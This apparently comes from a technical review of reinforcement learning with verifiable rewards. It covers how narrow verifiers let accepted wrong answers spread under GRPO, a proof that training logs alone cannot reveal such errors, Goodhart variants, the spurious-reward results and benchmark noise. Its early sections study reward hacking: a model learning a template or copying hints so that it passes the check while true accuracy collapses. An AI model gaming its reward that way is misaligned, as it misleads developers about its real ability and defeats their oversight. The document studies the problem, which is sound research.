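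Before reinforcement learning, the wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted responses. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training without a penalty reduced this share to 2.5% and brought true accuracy to about 98%. This is consistent with the formula, since the correct product was initially more common than the wrong answer on nearly every problem. With a penalty of β = 0.3, the share stayed at its original level and accuracy reached only 82%.

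The penalty thus preserves the base model's mix, whether good or bad. In the three-response example, it would help if the template starts ahead and hurt if the derivation starts ahead. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) also calculates how far a penalty can restrain accepted errors. If training starts from the reference model with pass rate p₀, the KL divergence can't exceed (1 − p₀)/β, and the probability of accepted errors can't change by more than the square root of half the divergence.

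For a starting pass rate of 30% and β = 1, the bound allows a change of up to 59 percentage points. With β = 0.1, the bound exceeds 100 points, so it rules out no change. It limits only the size of the change, so accepted errors may become more or less common.

### When the share of accepted errors grows

A real model has no separate logit for each response, because one set of parameters produces them all. Moya and colleagues therefore derive a condition that applies to any such model, as long as training follows the exact gradient in very small steps and the verifier stays fixed. They sort responses into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, a vector s points in the direction in which a change of parameters raises the log of the group's probability fastest. If q is the share of errors among accepted responses, that share grows exactly when

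(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The term containing q is the hack bias, which is never negative. Accepted errors earn the same reward as correct responses, so they pull each update towards such errors, and the pull gets stronger as their share of the accepted samples increases. This creates a feedback loop because the model generates its own training samples, so a stronger pull leads to more accepted errors in later samples.

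The other term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. For example, a model may get better at recognising a type of problem and laying out a tidy solution, which could favour the template over the derivation. If the changes mainly strengthen the steps of a real derivation, leakage is negative and can outweigh the hack bias.

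In the three-response example, leakage is −1 and the squared distance between s_H and s_G is 2, so the condition becomes 2q > 1. The template's share grows only if the template already makes up more than half of the accepted responses, and here it makes up two-thirds. This agrees with the rich-get-richer formula.

That threshold of one half applies only to separate logits. Moya and colleagues also trained simple models on artificial one-step decision problems, starting from different shares of accepted errors. With a starting share of 10%, both reward and correctness improved. With 30%, the share of errors grew, and correctness first improved and then declined. With 50%, correctness declined throughout the recorded training.

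If the pass rate rises fast enough, a model can give correct responses more often even as errors make up a growing share of the responses that pass. Moya and colleagues show that correctness falls only once the loss from this growing share of errors exceeds the gain from the rising pass rate. In the example, this happens at a benchmark score of about 75%.

The researchers also tested the prediction with a language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and correct last two digits, so copying the hint earned the reward. They first trained the model on demonstrations, of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but would have passed the check, and 40% would have failed it. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses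 to test prompts, but only 2.2% were fully correct.

This is strong evidence that a narrow check can make real GRPO training destroy an ability the model had begun to learn, but weak evidence of how often that happens, because the researchers taught a very small model the shortcut in advance and put the material for it in every prompt. The check also accepted wrong answers, whereas in competition mathematics the problem is more often a right answer with bad reasoning.

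### What the training record cannot reveal

To check the growth condition, a developer would need to know which accepted responses are errors. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone can't provide this information, even when it includes every prompt, response and verdict, along with the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients at every step.

The proof uses two hypothetical worlds with the same prompts, verifier, starting model and random choices. Every accepted response is correct in one world, while some accepted responses are wrong in the other. At the first step, both models receive the same prompt and produce the same response. The verifier returns the same result for both because its result doesn't depend on which world is real, so both models make the same update. The same holds for every later step.

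The two records are therefore identical, so an alarm based on the record goes off equally often in the world with errors and the world without them, which makes its detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate. Longer logs don't help, because they are identical too.

However the accepted responses divide into correct ones and errors, the record would be the same if those two labels were swapped. Any prediction from the record about whether a particular response is correct is therefore wrong under one of the two labellings, even if the developer knows that errors exist. Nor can an automatic correction based only on the record guarantee fewer errors without losing correct responses, because an update that reduces errors under one labelling reduces correct responses under the other.

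Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response and does not change during training. Allowing wrongful rejections would not make detection possible, since it only adds to the ways responses could be labelled correct or incorrect. The proof depends mainly on the assumption that nobody knows anything about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts, so every labelling of the accepted responses remains possible.

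In mathematics, people can usually learn more than the verdict shows. A reader may notice that a solution divides by an expression that might be zero, and a developer can try the model on altered problems. The theorem rules out a general guarantee from reward curves, gradients or other internal statistics alone, but not detection by these other means or a monitor that does well on a particular task. In the example, the benchmark score would rise from 30% to 100% in the same way if the template were a valid method. Any guarantee needs information from outside the record, such as audits that check whether some accepted responses are actually correct.

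### Which kind of Goodhart effect is this?

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms and note that they often occur together. In the simplest, regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest may not be the best. By selecting for right answers, the filter likewise selects for everything that produces them, not only derivations. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

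In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes a system into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Drift towards the more common response can cause this. At the start of training in the example, one right answer in three comes from a derivation, but only about one in fifteen does when the benchmark score reaches 99%. Someone who judged the check by the base model's solutions would by then trust it far too much.

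Causal Goodhart happens when someone intervenes on the measure in a way that bypasses the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't help them learn. Similarly, rewarding a model for writing down a remembered answer raises its score without improving its reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of training against learned reward models, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers may tend to be long, but rewarding length produces longer answers that are no better.

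In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with its own goals exploits the measure. The example doesn't require such an agent, because the template becomes more common through sampling and reinforcement alone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set the adversarial case aside because its models were too weak for such strategies, but that judgment was about the models of 2022.

The four labels help describe a failure, but they don't predict how large it will be. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) notes that Manheim and Garrabrant did not fully formalise the problem. Later mathematical work focuses on the size of the errors in the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the Goodhart effect is very weak. If extreme errors are common enough,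 then among the highest-scoring cases, results on the true goal can get worse as the measure rises.

A reward of 0 or 1 can't overrate any response by more than 1, so extreme reward errors can't be the cause when RLVR reduces true ability. In the example, true ability falls because gradient steps favour common responses.

Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why optimising a proxy can eventually lower the true reward. In their small environments, each policy (a rule for choosing actions) is a point that records how often it takes each action in each state, and all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction from inside the solid at first raises the true reward too. When the path reaches a face, it must turn to follow it, and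 the new direction may lower the true reward. This is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is small, and more likely as optimisation continues and the path turns again.

With three responses, the solid is a triangle. Moving straight towards higher proxy reward adds equal probability to the derivation and the template, until they reach 45% and 55% and no failures remain. The proxy reward is constant along that edge, so training stops there, with a better score on the altered problems than the filter gives. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow roughly this path, but policy gradients in the example do not, because the change in each response's probability is also scaled by that probability. True reward can therefore fall either in the way their geometry shows or through the rich-get-richer drift.

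They also derive a rule for stopping early, which requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. In their experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Estimating the angle directly would require an independent way to evaluate the true reward, such as expert judgment.

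## Why can scores rise when the reward says nothing about correctness?

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. The filter and the drift don't account for this gain, because both need a verifier that favors some responses over others. When a coin flip decides the reward, every response has the same expected reward, so the KL optimum is the base model and the average push on each response in small-step training is zero.

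Training can change a model even when the reward carries no information, and the main suspected cause is GRPO's clipping rule. Researchers have proposed that this change raises scores because the model adapts to an unfamiliar chat format, writes more of its solutions as code, or recalls answers it has seen before. Some critics doubt that the gain is consistent enough to need explaining.

### Five kinds of reward

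Shao and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on a public set of competition problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. They changed only the reward between runs. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, and the table shows its gains after 300 steps.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | The answer matches the known one | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The answer matches the base model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
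| Incorrect labels | The answer matches a wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | The response contains a box with something in it | 13.8 |

Majority voting is a weak but sensible reward, since the most common answer is often right. The last three rewards are spurious. For the incorrect labels, the researchers kept only the problems on which the majority answer was wrong, then rewarded that answer. They suggest this can still help because many wrong answers are close to the right ones, so the solutions that led to them may be largely sound. A response must also reach a readable answer to earn the reward.

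Neither reason applies when rewards are random. Many of the randomly rewarded responses are correct, but that doesn't explain the gains either, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and the penalised responses are correct just as often. Rewarding 70%, 50%, 30% or 0.1% of responses at random eventually produced similar gains of 15 to 20 points. At 0.1%, only about one problem in a batch of 64 has any rewarded response, so nearly all the problems contribute nothing to a given update. When no response ever earned a reward, the model did not change.

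The gains varied by benchmark. On AIME 2024, correct rewards raised the score by 15.3 points and random rewards by 10.2. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the training data of every model in the study, correct rewards did clearly better than the other four, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

The gains were also uneven across models. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative of the mathematics model, improved clearly with all the non-random rewards. Meta's Llama 3 models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly stayed flat or got worse with spurious rewards. The OLMo2 models made significant gains only with correct rewards. If the algorithm alone explained the gains, they would be similar in every model family.

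### Solutions written as code

One difference between the families is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes Python code in its solutions to 65% of MATH-500 problems, although it can't run the code. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it writes code for the distance formula, writes the program's output itself (10.816653826391969, which is correct) and then gives the exact answer, 3√13.

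Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. The base model is right 60.9% of the time when it writes code and 28% when it doesn't. (One of their tables gives 35% for the second figure, but only 28% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) With most of the rewards, the share of solutions with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps. With random rewards, it rose more slowly, to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed constant, the rise under random rewards would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the gain from those rewards.

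The researchers also changed the habit directly by forcing every response to begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. The untrained Qwen model gained 15.0 points, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct lost 21.6. When they instead rewarded only the word "python", more than 99% of the Qwen model's solutions contained code within 20 training steps, and its score rose at least as much as it had with the forced sentence. These tests show that changing a model's style can produce much of the gain without any information about correctness.

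Code can't be the whole explanation. When Shao and colleagues combined each reward with a ban on Python, the format reward no longer raised scores, but the incorrect labels still produced their full gain on MATH-500 and part of it on harder benchmarks. They suspect that other simple habits matter too, such as repeating less text. Correct rewards also kept raising scores under the ban. When correct rewards were used without the ban, code use rose at first, then fell as the model's accuracy in ordinary language improved.

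The reason code helps is harder to determine. The model may be good at tracing a program's steps without running it, or it may have memorised worked solutions containing code along with the problems. Shao and colleagues report that the model still answers correctly when the numbers in benchmark problems change, which suggests skill. But it stops writing code when the same problem is told as a different story, so familiar wording may trigger the habit.

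### How clipping can favour likely responses

GRPO samples a batch of rollouts and then makes several updates from it, eight in this experiment. By the second update, the model already differs from the one that wrote the rollouts. For each token, the algorithm computes the ratio

ρ = p / p_old

where p_old is the token's probability when the model sampled it and p is its current probability. With an advantage A and a clipping range of 0.2, each token contributes

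min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

to the quantity being maximised. If A is positive, the token stops receiving a push upwards once ρ exceeds 1.2. If A is negative, it stops receiving a push downwards once ρ drops below 0.8.

With random rewards, A is zero on average, so inside this range the upward and downward pushes cancel. Outside it, one kind is missing. Above 1.2 only the downward pushes remain, and below 0.8 only the upward ones do. If μ is the average size of the pushes in either direction, the net effect on ρ is

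- +μ when p is below 0.8 × p_old
- 0 in between
- −μ when p is above 1.2 × p_old

Clipping pulls tokens back towards their old probabilities, except that it can't push down a token that was very likely to begin with. Shao and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pushes it down but does push it up if it falls below 0.68. The same is true of every token that starts above 1/1.2, or about 83%, though the lower limit varies with the starting probability. In contrast, clipping pushes down a token that starts at 0.02 as soon as it passes 0.024.

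Over many batches, this could make the model repeat its most common patterns more and more. Whether the score rises then depends on how often those patterns lead to correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B favours code, which is associated with correct answers in that model. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2 writes code 98% of the time but is right in only 21% of those cases, compared with 40% when it uses ordinary language, so reinforcing its use of code would not help.

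To test the idea, Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, either by deleting it from the formula or by using each batch for a single update, which keeps ρ at 1. The average probability of the sampled tokens rose during training with clipping but stayed roughly level without it, and the score without clipping showed no reliable improvement in 650 steps. This evidence for the clipping explanation is shaky, because single-update runs make only an eighth as many updates, and some runs with clipping deleted from the formula reached high scores when repeated with different random seeds. In June 2025 the researchers left the exact mechanism to future work, but the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* presents clipping as the main explanation.

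### A replication that points the other way

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the random-reward experiment with the same model, training problems and main settings. They ran it several times without clipping and several times with clipping, which never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Scores often rose without clipping and could fall with it, nearly the opposite of the original result.

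They also calculate that, with these settings, the ordinary part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the part that clipping changes. This ratio alone doesn't rule out the clipping explanation, because it compares size and ignores direction. Over 2,400 updates (300 steps of eight), pushes in random directions mostly cancel and add up to about 49 times a single push, while pushes in the same direction would add up to 2,400 times a single push. Over a long run, consistent pushes from clipping could therefore match random ones 17 times as large. But the real ratio may be far higher than 17, and clipping's pushes don't all point the same way, so this calculation doesn't support the clipping explanation. The repeated runs are better evidence against it.

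The two groups partly agree. Chen and colleagues tracked entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible responses. Entropy fell in the runs with clipping and rose in those without, which fits the earlier finding that clipping makes sampled tokens more probable. They explain the rise with a model that chooses between two responses. Without clipping, random updates reduce this model's entropy on average if the likelier response has a probability below 82.4%, and increase it if the probability is above that.

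Researchers disagree about whether greater confidence raises the score. Chen and colleagues saw scores improve both when entropy fell, meaning the model became more confident, and when it rose. In one run on harder problems, entropy fell while the model settled on a poor solution. On this evidence, clipping makes the model more confident, but makes it more accurate only when the model has a favourable starting point.

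Chen and colleagues replace the clipping explanation with a model of how random rewards misassign credit. Suppose that n of the G rollouts on a problem are correct. Under a true reward, the correct rollouts would together receive n(G − n)/G in reward above the group mean. Chen and colleagues show that random rewards reduce this total to zero on average, with a variance of n(G − n)/(4G). With 16 rollouts, the standard deviation is 1 when 8 are correct and 0.48 when 15 are. A strong model gets most rollouts correct, so its training curve should be smoother, as they observed.

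But the average loss equals the original total. Correct rollouts therefore get no net push in either direction, so the calculation explains why strong models are steadier but not why they improve. The model may start from an unusually bad position, where even undirected changes are likely to help.

### An unfamiliar chat format

There is good evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score before training understates what it can already do. It is a base model that was not trained on conversations, but researchers often test it in the chat format of its conversational version, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Wu and colleagues found that this format substantially lowers the base model's accuracy. When they repeated the spurious-reward experiments on MATH-500, training mostly brought the base model up to the score it already had without the format. The Instruct model, which was trained on the format, gained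 very little.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* (2025), a follow-up post by Shao's team, showed how sensitive the model is to its prompt. Without any training, putting meaningless placeholder text around the question raised its MATH-500 score by 19.4 points, from 49.4% with the default prompt to about 69%. Training with random rewards brings the score to about 71%, and training with correct rewards brings it to about 78%. Measured from the better prompt, random rewards add only 2 points and correct rewards almost 10. The team picked this prompt because it scored well, which favors the untrained model, so both gains may be somewhat larger.

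Chandak, Goel and Prabhu critique claims that training made a model reason better, starting with *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that the trained model should at least beat the base model when the base model has a few worked examples in its prompt. Models trained with random rewards barely pass a test of this kind on MATH-500.

The chat format convincingly explains why there was so much room for improvement, but not what the model was doing when it reached 69%. A better prompt or training could bring out either skill or memory.

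### Finishing a problem from its first words

Wu and colleagues tested whether models had memorized problems by showing them only the beginning. In one example, the models saw just "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the start of the counting problem about 2^24. Qwen2.5-7B completed the problem word for word, including the number 2^24, then solved it and boxed 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question about divisors.

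They ran this test on six benchmarks. The table shows how often each model, given the first 60% of a problem, reproduced the remaining 40% word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen answered 2% correctly and Llama 1%. When given only 40% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen reproduced the missing text exactly for 39.2% of the problems and answered 41.2% correctly.

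Some endings are easy to guess, such as a request to simplify the answer. Given the first 80% of each LiveMathBench problem, the models each completed 5% of them word for word. Guessing therefore can't plausibly account for the 54.6% on MATH-500, and the model's training data almost certainly contained a large part of that benchmark. Many of its continuations also included worked solutions and Python code, so the data probably contained solutions too. This makes code reasoning hard to distinguish from recall, since a remembered solution may itself be written in code.

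Contamination does not prove that random rewards raise scores by prompting recall, because a model may also be able to solve the problems it remembers. The AIME results fit the recall explanation. Random rewards helped on the 2024 edition, which the model partly remembers, while the spurious rewards did little on the 2025 edition, which it doesn't remember. This comparison is only suggestive, because each edition has just 30 problems and the two may differ in difficulty.

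### Arithmetic that nobody has published

To remove memory from the experiment, Wu and colleagues generated new problems. Their benchmark, RandomCalculation, consists of arithmetic expressions built at random from the whole numbers 0 to 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes of them. It has 20 sets of 1,000 problems, for expressions that take from 1 to 20 steps. One five-step problem asks for

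45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81²

which is 8586.00036544592. No model can have memorised such problems, and the Qwen models' accuracy in the chat format declined steadily as the number of steps grew.

Answers with this many decimals almost never match exactly, so a reward of 0 or 1 would give the model next to nothing to learn from. Wu and colleagues used a graded reward instead:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

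Here, a is the model's answer, b is the true answer, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 8586 to the problem above earns 0.9998, while 8500, which is off by 1%, earns 0.495.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step ones, with 300 more of each kind for testing. With true rewards, performance climbed steadily and passed the untrained model's average best-of-16 reward, so training did more than make the model's existing best attempts reliable. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought at most small gains, and even smaller ones on the ten-step problems. They attribute these gains to learning the answer format. Inverted rewards, which are high for wrong answers and low for right ones, quickly ruined performance.

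These runs rule out the simple explanation that Qwen is strong enough at math to benefit from any reward. They also show that a true reward can produce real improvement on problems outside any training set. They do not isolate the effect of contamination, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than its novelty. Its problems have no words to interpret, its reward is graded, and its answers depend on long, precise arithmetic, where imitating a Python program might help less. If code reasoning caused the gains on MATH-500, random rewards could fail on RandomCalculation even if contamination played no role.

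Wu and colleagues also argue that clipping can only raise the probability of the high-probability tokens that make up memorised answers, while a typical token in their ten-step problems has a probability of about 0.5 and rarely leaves its clipping range of 0.4 to 0.6. By this reasoning, though, random rewards should help wherever the model is confident and right, including on new problems that it finds easy. The doubts that Chen and colleagues raised about clipping also apply to this argument.

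The researchers also compared responses from before and after training using ROUGE-L, a measure of text overlap that runs from 0 to 1. On MATH-500, the overlap was higher with random rewards (0.60) than with correct ones (0.56), which they interpret as a sign that the model was retrieving stored answers. But the same pattern appears on the ten-step calculations (0.25 and 0.19), where the model has no stored answers to retrieve, so random rewards may just change the model less.

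### Looking for recall inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked directly for recall in versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from the spurious-reward experiments. They first measured perplexity, or how improbable a text is under a model. A perplexity of 4 means the tokens are, on average, about as hard to predict as a random choice among four options.

When the Qwen model was trained on incorrect labels, its perplexity on the right answers to MATH-500 problems fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the problem, rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. On LiveMathBench, perplexity stayed high. Yan and colleagues conclude that the Qwen model gets worse at modelling the problem text as it learns to go directly from the problem to a stored answer. The results fit that explanation, but one would expect answer perplexity to fall in any training that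 makes right answers more common.

To find which layers trigger recall, Yan and colleagues copied internal activity from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, and checked whether this recovered the right answers. The feed-forward blocks, where many researchers think the model stores facts, mattered more than the attention blocks. Recovery stayed high through layer 20 and collapsed at layer 21. They therefore propose that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall and that later layers adapt to the signal.

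The researchers then edited the trained model. Before the edits, it scored 98% on a set of MATH-500 problems that they classed as leaked, compared with 78% for the base model. Restoring the original feed-forward weights in layers 18 to 20 lowered its score to 86%, removing 12 of the 20 points gained. On the corresponding MinervaMath problems, the score fell from 88% to 72%. On LiveMathBench, it stayed at 70% through every edit.

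A finer intervention scaled the activity of ten neurons at a time. In layer 18, reducing this activity lowered accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 3.8 points, and increasing it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Accuracy on the clean benchmark showed no consistent pattern.

All this is good causal evidence that the weight changes in layers 18 to 20 carry much of the gain. It is weaker evidence that they carry memories:

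- Yan and colleagues class a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A problem that the model had newly learned to solve would also qualify.
- They choose the ten neurons partly by whether their output favours the tokens of the true answer. Amplifying such neurons should help whether the answer comes from memory or from reasoning.
- They count MinervaMath as contaminated, but Wu and colleagues found almost no verbatim recall of it. The edit nevertheless cost more points there than on MATH-500.
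- Transplanting the change doesn't reproduce the gain. With the trained weights in layers 18 to 20 only, the model scored 42% on the MinervaMath problems, below the base model's 50%.

The last experiment is more selective. A detector reads the activity in layer 19 and damps 50 neurons only when a problem looks leaked. It fired on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that had changed from wrong to right, and 19 of the 128 became wrong again. It never fired on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, and fired on only 3 of 100 problems from another recent set. The detector clearly separates old problems from new ones, although it may be responding to the style of MATH-500. Because the model had answered all 128 problems correctly beforehand, any disturbance could lower the score but not raise it. Taken at face value, the result suggests that about 15% of the newly correct answers depended on the shortcut.

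Yan and colleagues also have evidence for the chat-format explanation. Accuracy on LiveMathBench rose slightly with spurious rewards, and the same problems improved whether the reward was correct, incorrect or random. Because the model has no stored answers to recall for that benchmark, they attribute the gains to better-formatted solutions.

### Gains outside the Qwen models

Chen and colleagues dispute that contamination explains the effect. They tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek-AI trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. With random rewards and no clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply around step 150 as the updates grew out of control. With clipping, its gains were comparable to those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

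This refutes the idea that only Qwen models benefit. It is weak evidence against contamination, because Chen and colleagues note that both the underlying Llama model and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500, the benchmark they used. Their better argument is that some contaminated models do not improve. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve in their runs, though Shao and colleagues saw it improve slowly. The scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated with little progress when they trained it on harder problems from past AIME contests, while two stronger models did improve on such problems. Stored answers may be necessary for the large gains on MATH-500, but they are evidently not sufficient.

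Other researchers doubt the effect itself. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards do not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harm it, and attributed the published gains to details of the algorithm and faults in evaluation. Results differ greatly between seeds, so this is a serious objection to any claim based on a few runs. It is a weaker objection to the basic observation, since three groups have now seen Qwen2.5-Math-7B improve on MATH-500 with random rewards.

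The chat format is the best-supported explanation for the size of the gain, because an irrelevant prompt recovers most of it without any training. Recall and code reasoning probably both contribute to the final score, but no experiment has cleanly separated their effects. A sharper test would use old and new word problems of equal difficulty, with the same format and a binary reward. If random rewards helped equally on both sets, that would suggest code or format was responsible, whereas gains on only the old problems would suggest recall.

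### Random rewards as a control

Whatever the mechanism, a gain on these benchmarks is poor evidence for a new training method if random rewards produce a similar gain. Shao and colleagues checked two methods for which large improvements had been reported with little supervision. One trains on the test problems, with majority votes as the answers, and the other trains on a single problem. Both worked well on Qwen models, and the second raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 26.0 points, but they often brought no gain on other model families. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including runs with spurious rewards as controls.

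The 7.7-point difference between the gains from correct and random rewards (29.1 − 21.4) doesn't measure how much mathematics the correct rewards taught the model, because the two runs didn't gain the same 21.4 points. Random rewards left the model writing code in almost all its answers, whereas correct rewards eventually moved it back towards ordinary language and made it more accurate there. Correct rewards were also clearly better than random ones on AIME 2025 and RandomCalculation, where recall can't help.

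## How much of a reported gain survives fair measurement and altered problems?

A reported gain can be too large even if the model has learned no shortcut. The researchers may have reported a lucky run, given the trained model more attempts than the base model, or tested the base model in a way that hid what it could do. Results on altered problems are informative only after researchers correct these faults. After these corrections, most of the gain from RLVR survives on tests with changed numbers, although the best-known figures suggest otherwise. Results on newer exams are more mixed.

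### Noise on a 30-problem exam

Suppose a model can solve half of all AIME-style problems. On one exam of 30 problems, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.091

or about 9 percentage points, so any score from 32% to 68% would be unremarkable. If two such models each took a different exam once, the standard error of the difference would be about 13 points.

Some of this noise comes from sampling, because a model writes a different response each time. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine open models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. Accuracy varied by 5 to 15 points, most on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on a different computer cluster moved AIME 2024 scores by up to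 8 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on exams this small.

The rest of the noise comes from which 30 problems the exam contains. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, averaged 52.3% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 6.3 points between runs. That leaves √(9.1² − 6.3²) ≈ 6.6 points for the choice of problems. Averaging ten runs cuts the noise between runs to 2 points but doesn't reduce the 6.6. Much of that 6.6 cancels when two models are tested on the same exam, so ten-run averages are a fair way to compare them on AIME 2024, but they are much less reliable for predicting whether the gain would appear on next year's exam.

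Reporting only the best run makes the problem worse by inflating the score. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of the same model averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs would average about 36%. That is close to the ten-run averages of the best models other teams built from it with reinforcement learning, such as DeepScaleR, which averaged 37.0%. DeepScaleR's gain of 8.3 points is about three times the standard error from sampling, so it is probably real on this exam, even though a single lucky run of the starting model could match its score.

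### Published scores and repeated ones

Some published gains nearly disappear when other researchers repeat the test. Open-RS3's developers reported that the model, also built from the 1.5-billion-parameter one, scored 46.7% on AIME 2024. Tu and colleagues measured 30.9%, averaged over 32 runs, and Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 29.7%, one point above the starting model's score.

Tu and colleagues compared 14 published scores of RLVR-trained models with their own runs, using the same family of prompts, the same verifier and matched sampling budgets. On AIME 2024, six of the seven published scores were too high, and the average gap across all seven was 5.2 points. On the other benchmarks, five of the seven published scores were too low. Picking checkpoints or settings by their AIME 2024 score would produce this pattern, but seven scores are too few to show that developers did this. The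 comparison also leaves out base models, whose scores may contain similar errors, so it doesn't show whether the reported gains were overstated.

### More attempts and fewer blanks

Tu and colleagues also criticise reports that compare a trained model's pass@k with a base model's pass@1. Suppose a model solves each problem on a benchmark 30% of the time. Its pass@1 is 30%, and its pass@8 is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. Comparing these two scores would show a 64-point gain with no change in the model. Averaging 64 single attempts, as DeepSeek-AI did, avoids this problem because it reduces noise without giving the model extra chances.

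A trained model can also score higher by answering questions it used to leave blank. Suppose a base model answers 600 of 1,000 four-option questions, gets 400 right and leaves the rest blank. After training, it guesses on the other 400 and gets 100 right. Its score rises from 40% to 50%, while its wrong answers rise from 200 to 500. The usual reward encourages guessing, since a wrong answer and a blank both earn 0 and a guess might earn 1.

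Tu and colleagues separated extra attempts from better answers by giving several models factual questions and comparing accuracy on the questions that every model in a family attempted. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered. A version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs left 76, and a version trained with reinforcement learning left 63. Accuracy on the shared questions was about 17% for all three. Nearly all the extra attempts therefore appeared with supervised training on reasoning, so reinforcement learning can't have caused them in this family, except indirectly through DeepSeek-R1's own training.

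The results for DeepSeek's larger models are more encouraging. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered and DeepSeek-R1 left 81. On the questions both models attempted, accuracy rose from 27.5% for V3 to 34.6% for R1. A single overall score would mix these two changes. R1's stated confidence also matched its accuracy better.

### Format or ability?

A base model that doesn't put its answers where the grader looks will get a low score, and almost any later training can then seem to teach it mathematics. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, for example, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to disprove false statements, each made by removing one condition from a true theorem. The model had to supply an object that meets the remaining conditions but breaks the conclusion, and a program checked it. They first used supervised fine-tuning on 1,000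 examples, then GRPO with the program providing the reward. None of the examples came from the usual mathematics benchmarks, yet scores on those benchmarks rose.

| Benchmark | Base model | After fine-tuning | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 13% | 55% | 65% |
| GSM8K | 83% | 82% | 88% |

On MATH-500, 42 points of the 52-point gain came from fine-tuning that took less than five minutes. The model is unlikely to have learned so much school mathematics from a few minutes of counterexamples. Zouak and colleagues explain that the base model scored 13% largely because it did not follow the answer format, which the fine-tuning taught it.

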